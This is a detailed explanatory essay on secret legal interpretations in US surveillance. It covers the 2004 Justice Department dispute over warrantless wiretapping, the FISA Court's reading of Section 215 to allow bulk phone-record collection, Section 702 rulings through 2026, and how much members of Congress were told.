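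Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Mueller wrote one by hand in the middle of the night. On March 12 Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone. Comey thought afterward that the president's staff had not fully informed him of the department's objections. But Comey did not pull the FBI out, because Goldsmith had advised him that the president's decision that the program was lawful bound the whole executive branch, including the acting head of the Justice Department. The department could refuse to endorse the program but had no legal means of stopping it. On March 16 Gonzales told Comey in a letter that the president had settled the question. The next day, however, Bush ended or modified the activities that the lawyers could not support.

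### The 2004 theory and the reply to it

OLC completed a new 108-page opinion on May 6. In it, Goldsmith (2004) found "express authority" for the program in the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed shortly after the September 11 attacks to let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Armies have always tried to intercept enemy communications, so Goldsmith reasoned that Congress had approved this too and had in effect exempted it from FISA. This theory put the president in a much stronger position than Yoo's had, because it treated the program as something Congress had allowed.

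The main reply relies on the 15-day provision that Yoo had ignored. Congress had already limited warrantless surveillance to 15 days after a formal declaration of war, and a resolution that does not mention surveillance is unlikely to have replaced that limit with open-ended permission. A defender could say that the 15 days were meant to give Congress time to pass wartime rules, and that the resolution was such a rule. But Congress amended FISA that autumn, in the Patriot Act, without changing the limit. emptywheel's *The March–and April or May–2004 Changes to the Illegal Wiretap Program* raises a narrower objection. The resolution covers only those who carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, or who harbored them, and the program's revised targeting rules may have reached further.

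Goldsmith had two fallback arguments. The first was that if the resolution's meaning was uncertain, lawyers should read it in the president's favor to avoid a constitutional conflict. The second, if that failed, was that FISA was unconstitutional as applied to this surveillance. This second argument was close to Yoo's main one, although Goldsmith had done far more work to reach it and would not defend everything the NSA was doing.

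Outsiders could not evaluate any of this until *The New York Times* revealed part of the program in December 2005. The Justice Department then published much of the reasoning from the May memo to defend that part. When the government first released the two memos, it blacked out all but eight sentences of Yoo's. A commentator in HuffPost thought the visible parts were "remarkably similar". Goldsmith had already written on his blog that nobody could understand his views without reading the whole memo and other classified documents. The government released a fuller text in September 2014. According to emptywheel (2014), the acting head of OLC had acknowledged earlier that year that the opinion was still in force, years after the program it was written for had ended.

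### From presidential orders to statutes

The administration moved the program under the FISA Court in stages. The court approved the collection of internet metadata in July 2004 and of phone records in May 2006. The content of calls and emails came last because FISA had the strictest rules for collecting it. A judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and that the target was using, or about to use, each of the "facilities" under surveillance.

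FISA does not define "facilities", which lawyers had normally taken to mean a particular phone number or email account. In an application filed on December 13, 2006, the Justice Department proposed that the word could also mean the large gateways that carry international traffic. A judge would approve surveillance of the gateways, and NSA staff would choose the foreign numbers and addresses to search for. Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this interpretation in January 2007 and issued a separate order for numbers and addresses inside the United States. The last presidential order expired on February 1.

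The foreign order soon needed renewing, and the request went to a different judge, Roger Vinson. That spring he rejected the earlier reading. He held that the facilities were the individual numbers and addresses, and that a judge, not the NSA, had to find probable cause for them. He later approved a more restrictive version. The meaning of a public statute had changed twice in a few months, and only a small group of people knew. Still, the renewal had put the government's theory before a judge who had no part in approving it. The presidential program had no such review for its first year and a half, because the lawyer who advised Ashcroft on each renewal had written the original opinion.

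The administration then sought legislation from Congress. The Protect America Act of August 2007 loosened FISA's rules for people believed to be abroad, and after it expired, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. Section 702 of that act lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The Offices of Inspectors General concluded that the 2008 law gave the government broader power over international communications than Bush's orders had under the publicly acknowledged part of the program.

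### How well the internal checks worked

Arguably, the system worked. Lawyers appointed by the president's own party told the White House that part of a prized counterterrorism program had no legal basis. They held their position under great pressure, and the president gave way. The threat of resignations helped, and secrecy may have strengthened that threat. Goldsmith recalled a fear that a wave of departures would "spark a panic" and expose the program.

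The objections came more than two years late, and they depended on a change of personnel. The White House had wanted Yoo to succeed Bybee as head of OLC, where he would have been in charge of reviewing his own opinions, but Ashcroft blocked the appointment and Yoo left. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blamed the delay largely on the White House's restrictions. It thought Ashcroft had been in a position to press for more lawyers, but could not determine how hard he had tried. The review had a limited effect, because most of the program continued for almost three more years on a theory that the public could not examine until the leak.

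The secrecy also delayed an investigation of the lawyers. In 2006 Gonzales, by then Attorney General, asked Bush to give security clearances to the department's ethics investigators so that they could examine how its lawyers had handled Stellar Wind, but Bush at first refused.

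## How the FISA Court read "relevant" to cover nearly all phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. It did not mention phone records or bulk collection. In May 2006 the FISA Court accepted the government's argument that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, and its judges then renewed the program about every 90 days. None of them wrote an opinion explaining why the records qualified until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked one of the orders.

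### How the court handles an application

The government first sends the court a proposed application, and a staff lawyer checks whether it meets FISA's requirements. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the staff lawyers look for flaws in the government's reasoning but do not argue against it as an opposing party would. A single judge then decides, sometimes after a hearing at which officials testify. At the time of the report, FISA gave the judge no way to ask for outside views before approving an application.

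Other courts also hear only from the government when they consider wiretaps and search warrants. Former FISA Court judges told the board, an independent agency within the executive branch, that they were comfortable with this for individual targets but that hearing opposing views would greatly improve their decisions on whole programs. A new program may depend on a new reading of a statute, and a judge who hears only one side may never learn the best argument against that reading.

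Each judge who renewed the phone records program signed a classified "primary order" with the rules for the NSA and a "secondary order" to each phone company. Employees who received a secondary order could tell only a lawyer, people whose help they needed to comply, and anyone else the FBI approved. A company could ask the court to set its order aside, but Judge Claire Eagan noted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013) that no recipient of any Section 215 order had ever done so. Customers, who had more reason to object, did not know about the orders.

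The court's approval of nearly all final applications is weak evidence that it is a rubber stamp, though critics often cite it as proof. The government can narrow or drop a request after the court has seen a proposed application, and if it does so because of a judge's doubts, the statistics don't show a denial. In July 2013, for example, Eagan reviewed a proposed application before scheduling a hearing. The FBI submitted the final one on the day of the hearing, and she issued the order the next day.

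However, revisions fix only the problems that the judge or the staff notice. The rate also counts an order for one suspect's records the same as an order for a whole company's. The phone records program was approved dozens of times by many judges, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse points out, but these approvals were not independent tests of the theory, because each judge after the first was deciding whether to stop a program that colleagues had already found lawful.

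### From one suspect's records to everyone's

When Congress created the business records power in 1998, the FBI could seek records only from common carriers, such as airlines, and from hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. It also needed "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits in 2001 and let the FBI seek "any tangible things" for an authorized investigation to protect against terrorism.

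In March 2006 Congress added the word "relevant" to Section 215, partly to reassure people who thought the provision was too broad. The FBI now had to give the court facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. Congress also told judges to presume some records relevant, such as those about a suspected foreign agent or someone in contact with one. Government lawyers were already planning to use the same provision for the NSA's secret program.

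Their model was a ruling from July 2004, when Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata. She acted under FISA's provision on pen registers, devices that record whom a person contacts but not what they say. That provision also required relevance to an investigation. Kollar-Kotelly called the request an "exceptionally broad form of collection" and accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would be directly relevant. She still found that all of it met the relevance standard, because the NSA needed to collect on a large scale to find the few terrorist communications. She deferred to senior officials on whether the method was reasonably effective. But her order limited collection to channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorist messages.

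The phone companies were still supplying records on the president's authority alone. *The New York Times* exposed part of the warrantless program in December 2005, and *USA Today* was investigating the phone records. The companies grew nervous, so the government sought a court order that would compel them to help. In a memorandum dated May 23, 2006, it argued that all the records were relevant "because the success of this investigative tool depends on bulk collection".

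The government's lawyers relied heavily on the 2004 ruling but did not discuss whether its limit on channels mattered. They also did not discuss whether Section 215 allowed daily deliveries of new records, whether the NSA could receive records that the statute assigned to the FBI, or whether a separate privacy law barred phone companies from handing over the records. An opposing lawyer would probably have raised all these points. Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order the next day. He stated that the application met the statute's requirements and devoted much of the order to rules for handling the records.

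The main safeguard was that NSA analysts could search the archive only with a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist group named in the application. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the NSA had been violating this rule every day since early in the program. The court had not known about the violations for more than two years. An automated "alert list" compared incoming records with nearly 18,000 numbers that interested analysts, but fewer than 2,000 of them had met the standard. The NSA explained that it had interpreted the court's secret order as applying the rule only to "archived" data, and not to records on their way into its databases. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity".

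The NSA reported other violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realizing it. Two others later used 280 foreign numbers without checking that they met the standard. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith and attributed the violations to the program's complexity and size.

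In March 2009 Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. But officials had repeatedly told the court that the program was vital to national security, and he decided it would not be prudent to stop the collection. Instead, he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search. That June the government reported that the NSA had put search results containing information about Americans into a database that other agencies could open. In September Walton let the NSA approve its own searches again, under more detailed rules. He had depended on the government to report its violations and to tell him how valuable the program was.

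Eagan's opinion of August 29, 2013 was the first in which a judge explained the legal reasoning for the phone program. She started with the Constitution, citing *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial because they have already given those numbers to the phone company. *Smith* involved one suspect, but Eagan reasoned that if one person has no protected interest in such records, collecting millions of people's records does not create one.

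She gave "relevant" in Section 215 its ordinary meaning, so the records needed only "some bearing" on an investigation. She compared Section 215 with the law that lets criminal investigators get the same kind of records. Under that law, they must offer "specific and articulable facts" and show that the records are material as well as relevant. Because Congress had left both requirements out of Section 215, she inferred that it wanted a lower standard. She added that Congress had effectively approved the court's interpretation by renewing the statute in 2011.

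Judge Mary McLaughlin adopted Eagan's analysis in October 2013. Another judge called her reasons "sound" in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2014). William Pauley, a federal trial judge in New York who heard a public challenge by the ACLU, also accepted the argument in December 2013. He found bulk records relevant because they allowed the NSA to search comprehensively.

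### Testing the argument

Eagan reasoned that because terrorists use telephones, some phone records would help investigators, but nobody could tell in advance which ones. If the NSA waited until it had identified a suspect's number, it would lose most of the record of that person's past contacts. It therefore needed a complete archive to search, and Eagan concluded that the whole archive was relevant "out of necessity".

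The board called this circular, because the records became relevant only once the government had built a tool that needed all of them. Terrorists also open bank accounts, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, so by the same reasoning everyone's bank records would become relevant if the government developed a good way of searching them. A supporter could reply that necessity is a real limit, since the government has to persuade a judge that a narrower request would fail, though in a secret hearing only the government presents evidence on that.

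Eagan also relied on the restrictions that applied after collection. She said Congress had made records easier to obtain in exchange for strict rules on their use. This is the best defense of her reading, because the NSA was supposed to need a specific suspicion before it searched the records. The board replied that the relevance requirement limits what the government may acquire, so later restrictions on use cannot satisfy it. The court's approach also depended heavily on safeguards, and the violations found in 2009 showed that the NSA had not followed them.

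In an August 2013 white paper, the administration offered another defense, arguing that "relevant" already had a broad legal meaning, especially for grand juries, which investigate crimes and can demand documents by subpoena. A court will enforce such a demand unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of documents will yield relevant information. This standard seems to favor the government, since a complete set of phone records would almost certainly contain something useful, but it leaves open how investigators may define the category.

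The broadest grand jury subpoena the government cited covered two years of wire transfers of $1,000 or more from one Western Union office, at the Royalle Inn in Kansas City. Investigators had evidence that drug dealers were sending money from there. The appeals court upheld the subpoena but suggested that the trial judge consider narrowing it to protect innocent customers. In another case, a doctor suspected of fraud had to produce more than 15,000 patient files. The doctor was the target of the investigation, so the files as a whole were likely to contain evidence. The board found that the facts of the case limited the request in every precedent the government cited. For the phone program, the government had shown only that terrorists make calls and that the NSA needed the records in bulk.

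The government answered that terrorism investigations are unusually broad and aim to prevent attacks before anyone knows who is planning them. The board agreed that this would make more records relevant than in an ordinary criminal case, but it did not accept that an investigation's importance could make unrelated records relevant. The government acknowledged that none of the precedents involved collection on this scale, so the precedents alone could not settle the question.

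The rest of Section 215 fits the program even less well. The statute refers to "an authorized investigation", but the government listed several terrorist groups and claimed the records were relevant to its investigations of all of them. The FBI could not use Section 215 for a "threat assessment", a preliminary inquiry that requires no specific facts. An order had to name "the date" for handing over the records and allow time to assemble them. This suggests a single delivery of existing documents, but the companies had to send new records every day for 90 days. FISA's pen register provision already covered the collection of future phone records, and it required the government to identify particular lines or facilities.

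The statute also says five times that the FBI will receive the records. Before approving an application, a judge had to find that it listed the FBI's procedures for protecting Americans' information. The FBI never received the raw records, so the judges instead found that the application listed procedures "the government proposes to follow". The board thought each of these problems was a reason to reject the court's reading. It also concluded that the program violated the separate law on phone companies' customer records. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, did not join its conclusion that Section 215 failed to authorize the program.

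### Three hops from one number

The search rule protected fewer people than it might seem to, because an analyst could follow a chain of contacts outward from the original number, or "seed". The first "hop" reached everyone in contact with the seed, the second reached their contacts, and the third reached the contacts of those people. The board worked through an example in which every number has 75 new contacts:

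- First hop: 75 numbers
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

One search would therefore reach 427,576 phone numbers, including the seed and the first two hops. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, which would give more than 120 million numbers if none of the chains overlapped. The true total would be lower because friends and relatives share many contacts.

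The result also depends heavily on the number of contacts and hops. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) traces a widely cited figure of 2.5 million numbers to an assumption of 40 contacts per person. That figure includes a step beyond the third hop because the NSA could also see the numbers that had called the people at that hop. A presidential review group found that the NSA rarely used the third hop, and President Obama limited searches to two hops in January 2014. The group estimated that two hops would still reach 10,000 numbers if each had 100 contacts, PBS reported.

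Even these estimates may be too low. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that under a later program limited to two hops, the NSA obtained data on more than 19 million numbers in one year from 14 court orders. That is about 1.4 million numbers per order, compared with 5,625 in the board's earlier example. Businesses and other heavily used numbers may account for much of the difference.

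The court also loosened the safeguards in 2012. It let the NSA run automatic searches on all approved seeds and put every record within three hops into a database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspicion about the number they searched. The court's orders did not require a log of those searches. Eagan wrote in 2013 that the court had never authorized "wholesale 'data mining' or browsing". That was true of the full archive, but the NSA could apply its full range of analytic methods to the records in the corporate store.

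### What the program found

The board reviewed classified evidence and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It knew of no instance in which the records had directly helped uncover a previously unknown plot or stop an attack. In about seven years, they had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

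The records did give investigators extra leads on the contacts of known suspects, although these mostly duplicated what the FBI could find by other means. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no connection to the United States, which saved investigators time. From May 2006 to May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports with about 2,900 phone numbers. The board concluded that these benefits did not justify collecting the whole country's phone records.

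This finding also matters for the legal argument, because the judges had found bulk collection relevant partly on the government's assurance that it was necessary. A program can be useful without stopping an attack, and officials may have believed this one was. But there was no opposing party before the FISA Court to ask what the program had achieved.

### The public courts and the end of the program

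The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed Pauley's decision in the ACLU's case in May 2015. The judges held that bulk collection did not meet Section 215's relevance requirement. In a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*, the court said the government was claiming that a vast amount of admittedly irrelevant data was relevant because it might help the NSA "at some unknown time in the future". The court decided the case on the statute alone and did not rule on the Constitution. Congress could therefore override the decision by passing a new law, as Judge Sack pointed out in his concurring opinion in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*.

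The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, according to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned the bulk collection of phone records. The ACLU reported that the FISA Court granted the government's request to restart the program for a 180-day transition period. Later that year Judge Gerard Lynch of the Second Circuit wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding of the key term 'relevance'" (quoted in emptywheel, 2015).

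Under the replacement program, the government needed a FISA Court order based on reasonable suspicion about a specific number or other search term. By August 2019, the NSA had suspended this program too and deleted its records, according to a letter from the Director of National Intelligence cited by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

The Ninth Circuit became the second appeals court to rule on the original program in *United States v. Moalin* (2020). The defendants were Somali immigrants in Southern California convicted over $10,900 sent to support a terrorist group in Somalia. One of them, Basaaly Moalin, was the suspect in the only case the board had identified as a possible success for the program. The court held that the government had to show that records were relevant to a particular authorized investigation before it collected them, so the program had violated FISA.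 It also thought the program might have violated the Fourth Amendment.

The court nonetheless upheld the defendants' convictions. According to Justia's summary, the judges reviewed the classified record and found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The court also said that government officials had publicly given an impression of the program's role in the case that was inconsistent with that record.

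## Secret rulings on Section 702, from 2011 to March 2026

Section 702 remained in force after the phone records program ended. Under it, the FISA Court reviews a yearly "certification" from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, rather than finding probable cause for each target as Congress designed it to do in 1978. The court also reviews the procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching ("querying") what they have collected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the court either orders the government to fix any shortcomings or approves the package for up to a year. The government can then send companies "directives" that require them to help.

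Section 702 targets must be foreigners believed to be abroad, but the agencies also get the messages Americans send to those targets. The NSA chose 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than the year before, as Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. The program contributes to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026). A judge's misreading of the law in a Section 702 opinion can affect every target and everyone they write to, whereas the same mistake in an ordinary wiretap case affects one target.

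### The 2011 opinion on domestic messages

In May 2011 the government told the court that it had been collecting more than the judges had understood. The NSA got most of its Section 702 internet messages from companies that ran email and similar services. About 9 percent came from "upstream" collection, in which equipment on the internet's main cables scanned passing traffic for targets' addresses. It captured whole "transactions", which could bundle several messages, such as the list that loads when someone opens an inbox. If one message in the bundle contained a target's address, the NSA got them all. Some were messages between people inside the United States, which Section 702 forbids the government to collect intentionally.

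To find out how many domestic messages it was collecting, the NSA had staff read a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the more than 13 million it had collected upstream in the first half of the year. Judge John Bates estimated from the results that the NSA was acquiring between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles of messages a year that contained at least one wholly domestic message. It was also collecting roughly 46,000 single domestic messages a year, for example when an email between two Americans mentioned a target's address and traveled through a foreign server. The total of up to 56,000 a year was about 0.2 percent of upstream collection, but the statute was meant to exclude domestic messages.

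On October 3, 2011, Bates ruled that the collection itself satisfied the statute, because Congress had prohibited only the intentional acquisition of messages known at the time to be domestic, and the NSA's equipment could not tell which messages were domestic. But the NSA was keeping the bundles for up to five years without trying to find and remove the messages unrelated to a target. Bates held that its procedures for handling the bundles violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program. One of the earlier two concerned the phone records.

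Bates gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop the affected collection. It chose to segregate the riskiest bundles, restrict who could open them and cut the retention period to two years, and he approved the new rules in November. The NSA later deleted the upstream data it had collected under the old rules.

This review was much more searching than the one the phone records program had received. The court demanded facts, made its own calculations and ruled against the government on constitutional grounds. But the review depended on the government's own disclosure, which came nearly three years after the program began. In the same opinion, Bates also approved a looser privacy rule that let the NSA search its other Section 702 data for Americans' names and addresses.

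The public could not read the opinion for almost two years. Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in December 2012, while the opinion was classified. EFF sued for it under FOIA, and in June 2013 the government was still opposing its release, according to Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013). The government released a redacted version that August, after Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2017, the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after it reported that its analysts had been breaking the 2011 rule against searching upstream data for Americans.

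### Which companies have to help

The next dispute was over whom the government could compel. Section 702 directives go to an "electronic communication service provider", which until 2024 covered phone companies, email and cloud-storage providers, and "any other communication service provider" with access to people's communications. A company that received a directive argued that it was none of these. The FISA Court agreed in 2022, and the Court of Review upheld that decision in 2023. The judges added that if the definition left a gap, Congress could change it.

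The government published both opinions in 2023 but blacked out what kind of company it was. People familiar with the matter later told *The New York Times* that it was a data center for cloud computing. The government has not confirmed this.

In April 2024 Congress broadened the definition to cover any other "service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that might do so. Access to a router or a server is enough, even if the provider doesn't offer a communication service. Congress exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities after critics pointed out that an earlier draft would have covered them. The remaining category is still very broad and could include an office landlord or a cleaning company, since both have access to the tenants' wiring.

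Supporters of the change said they did not intend any such use. The Justice Department promised in a letter to use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court case, and to report to Congress on how it was applying the wording. Congress apparently wrote the law so broadly because a precise definition would have revealed what the courts had redacted. Unlike Section 215, which looked narrow in public but was read broadly in secret, this law is very broad in its public text. The limit on it depends on a classified fact and a promise that a later Attorney General could withdraw.

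Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged the problem and promised to narrow the wording later that year. His committee's annual intelligence bill would have restricted the new category to the type of provider at issue in the 2022 and 2023 opinions, though readers of the statute would still have had to guess which type that was. The final bill, which Congress passed in December 2024, left out the restriction. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of June 2026, a pending Senate bill would narrow the definition and add a warrant requirement.

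### The filters

The court's latest known ruling on Section 702 is dated March 17, 2026, and is still secret. Outsiders know about it from unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress, from anonymous sources and from senators who have read it.

The issue began with a tool the FBI was using in 2024. After searching for a foreign target, an analyst could open a drop-down menu of people who had been in contact with that target, choose one and see that person's messages. Some of these people were Americans. When the FBI searches for an American directly, an agent has to record a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits the searches. The FBI was not treating choices from the menu as searches for Americans, so none of these checks took place.

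According to a declassified opinion of March 2025, the Justice Department found out in August 2024 and concluded that choosing a name "resulted in queries of raw information". The tool was running new searches, not just sorting the results of an old one. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) adds that the government lacked the records to check whether those searches had followed the rules. The FBI turned the tool off.

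A year later the court found that the problem was wider. Savage and Barnes reported that the FBI had another tool like it, and that other agencies with access to the raw data, such as the CIA and the NSA, had built their own filters. The judge reportedly held that using a filter to find an American's messages counts as a query for that American's information. The agencies would have to redesign the tools to follow the stricter rules or, apparently, stop using those functions.

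The government's view was that filtering was not a query, according to *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*, a *Washington Post* story carried by the Daily Herald. This view has some merit, because the analyst has already made a lawful search for a foreigner, and the American's messages are among the results. Reading through them by hand would not be a new search, so it is not obvious why using a tool to do the same thing faster should be one. A filter also shows an American's contacts only with people the government is already targeting.

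But the query rules are meant to make agents justify seeking a particular American's messages, and an agent who picks the American's name from a menu is seeking those messages. If that choice doesn't count as a query, any agent who knows one of an American's foreign contacts can avoid the rules. The Justice Department's own finding about the earlier tool also weakens the analogy with reading by hand, although outsiders can't check whether the newer tools work the same way.

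Whether searches made through the filters count as queries also affects the program's statistics. The FBI reported 7,413 queries for Americans' information in 2025, and supporters of Section 702 have cited its improved record as a reason to renew the law unchanged. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the counts and audits are unreliable because they left out searches made through the filters. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, called the ruling a sign that "the oversight system is working". Both may be right. The court caught the problem, but only after agencies had relied on their own definition of a query, and two years after Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches.

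It is harder to say how serious the problem was. According to the talking points, the court found that the "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", which sounds like an objection to a plan. But Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the longest-serving member of either intelligence committee, has read the opinion, and in an April 13 letter to colleagues Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had found "major compliance problems". On June 3 Wyden (2026) called them "serious abuses" that affected Americans' rights, and put the details in a classified letter for senators to read in a secure office. Wyden wants a warrant requirement and the administration wanted a renewal without changes, so both had reasons to describe the ruling in terms that helped their case.

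The Justice Department appealed in April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). The outcome is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the March ruling's interpretation of "query" still applies.

The larger question is whether the government needs a warrant at all to search the collected messages for an American. The FISA Court has rejected the argument that it does. But a federal appeals court gave that argument some support in 2019, and a trial judge in New York accepted it in the same case in December 2024, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

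### Surveillance after the statute lapsed

The March ruling also renewed the certification for a year. The renewal soon became important because Section 702 was about to expire. Congress extended the statute twice for short periods in the spring. Democratic support then collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On June 11, the House failed to pass another extension before leaving for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The statute was automatically repealed the next day.

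The collection continued under a transition clause in the 2008 law, which provides that any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect" until its expiration date. The certification lasts until March 17, 2027, and the FISA Court keeps its power to supervise the program until then. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposed a renewal without reforms, says the Justice Department acknowledged in writing in 2024 that collection would continue after a lapse.

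Supporters of renewal worried, with some reason, that companies would refuse to cooperate. In 2024, two major providers had warned that they would stop cooperating at midnight if the law expired. But the companies' legal position is weak. Yahoo refused to comply in 2008, when the law that preceded Section 702 had lapsed, and the FISA Court ordered it to. Congress then strengthened the transition clause. A company that refuses a valid directive faces fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that complies keeps its immunity from lawsuits, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Companies can still challenge a directive before the FISA Court.

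If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target after March 2027. In a June letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Republican committee chairmen Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify what it would lose and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Depending on what it covered, such an order could revive the argument over presidential power and FISA that John Yoo and Jack Goldsmith addressed in their secret opinions.

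### The overdue opinion

Senators in both parties tried to get the March opinion released before Congress voted. Cotton and Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence that a declassification review was already under way and that they expected a public version within 15 days. The administration did not release one by May 15. Senator Wyden's office pointed out in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* that federal law required release within 180 days in any case.

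That period ended on September 13. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion was still secret eleven days later. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff raised the matter in a letter dated October 26. Three days later, Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration was breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the opinion under FOIA in October and sued on November 24 after the intelligence director's office failed to respond.

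The administration told Congress in talking points that it was "working expeditiously to understand the mission impact" of the order, and it then appealed. It does not appear to have given a public reason for missing the deadline. The appeal may be part of the explanation, and redacting descriptions of classified search tools takes time. But the government published the previous year's opinion, which also described a filter, within about six months.

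The program continues under the March order and the transition clause, which is a public statute. The clause only continues what the court approved, and the public cannot read the court's reasons or the conditions it set. EPIC calls the order the only legal document keeping the program alive, which is slightly too strong because the clause also plays a part.

There may be another secret interpretation. In a speech quoted in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026), Wyden described "another example of secret law related to Section 702" that directly affects Americans' privacy. He had asked several administrations to declassify it, so it must be older than the March ruling. He predicted that people would be "stunned" by how long it had stayed secret.

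By early December the opinion was still classified and Congress had not renewed the statute. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Jim Himes, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, wanted to act before the new members arrived. He warned that "a very different 702" would emerge from the next Congress. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposed any renewal in the outgoing Congress without major reforms.

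## What members of Congress were told

Wyden had read the March 2026 opinion on Section 702, but he could warn the public about it only in general terms. Members of the intelligence committees have often been in that position. Congress's knowledge of a secret interpretation can also matter in court, because government lawyers have argued that when Congress renews a statute, it approves officials' existing interpretation.

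### Levels of notice

The "Gang of Eight" consists of the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. A 1980 law lets the president limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to these eight people. The president must first decide that the limit is essential to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests (Erwin 2013, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*). Since 2010 the president has also had to give the committees' other members a general description of what the eight were told.

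For sensitive programs that only collect information, agencies sometimes brief just the four committee leaders, the "Gang of Four". No statute provides for this practice, but the committees' leaders have generally accepted it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Bush administration first told Congress about warrantless surveillance this way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

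Members who wanted fuller briefings on that program argued that the exception in the 1980 law did not apply because the program was not a covert action. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, Alberto Gonzales replied that officials had to inform Congress only as far as they could while protecting sensitive sources and methods.

The executive branch normally reports less sensitive activities to every member of the two intelligence committees, and the judiciary committees also receive significant FISA Court opinions. Most of the 535 members of Congress sit on none of these committees and learn about a classified program only if someone offers them a briefing or a document to read in a secure room.

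### What a briefed member may do

In 2006 Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller had raised the same problem in a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney in July 2003 about the warrantless surveillance program. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it, without consulting staff or counsel.

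In principle, a member could read a secret opinion aloud in the Senate or House. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects legislators from prosecution for what they say as part of their legislative work. Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause covered Gravel and his aide for the meeting, but not for arranging to have a private company publish the papers.

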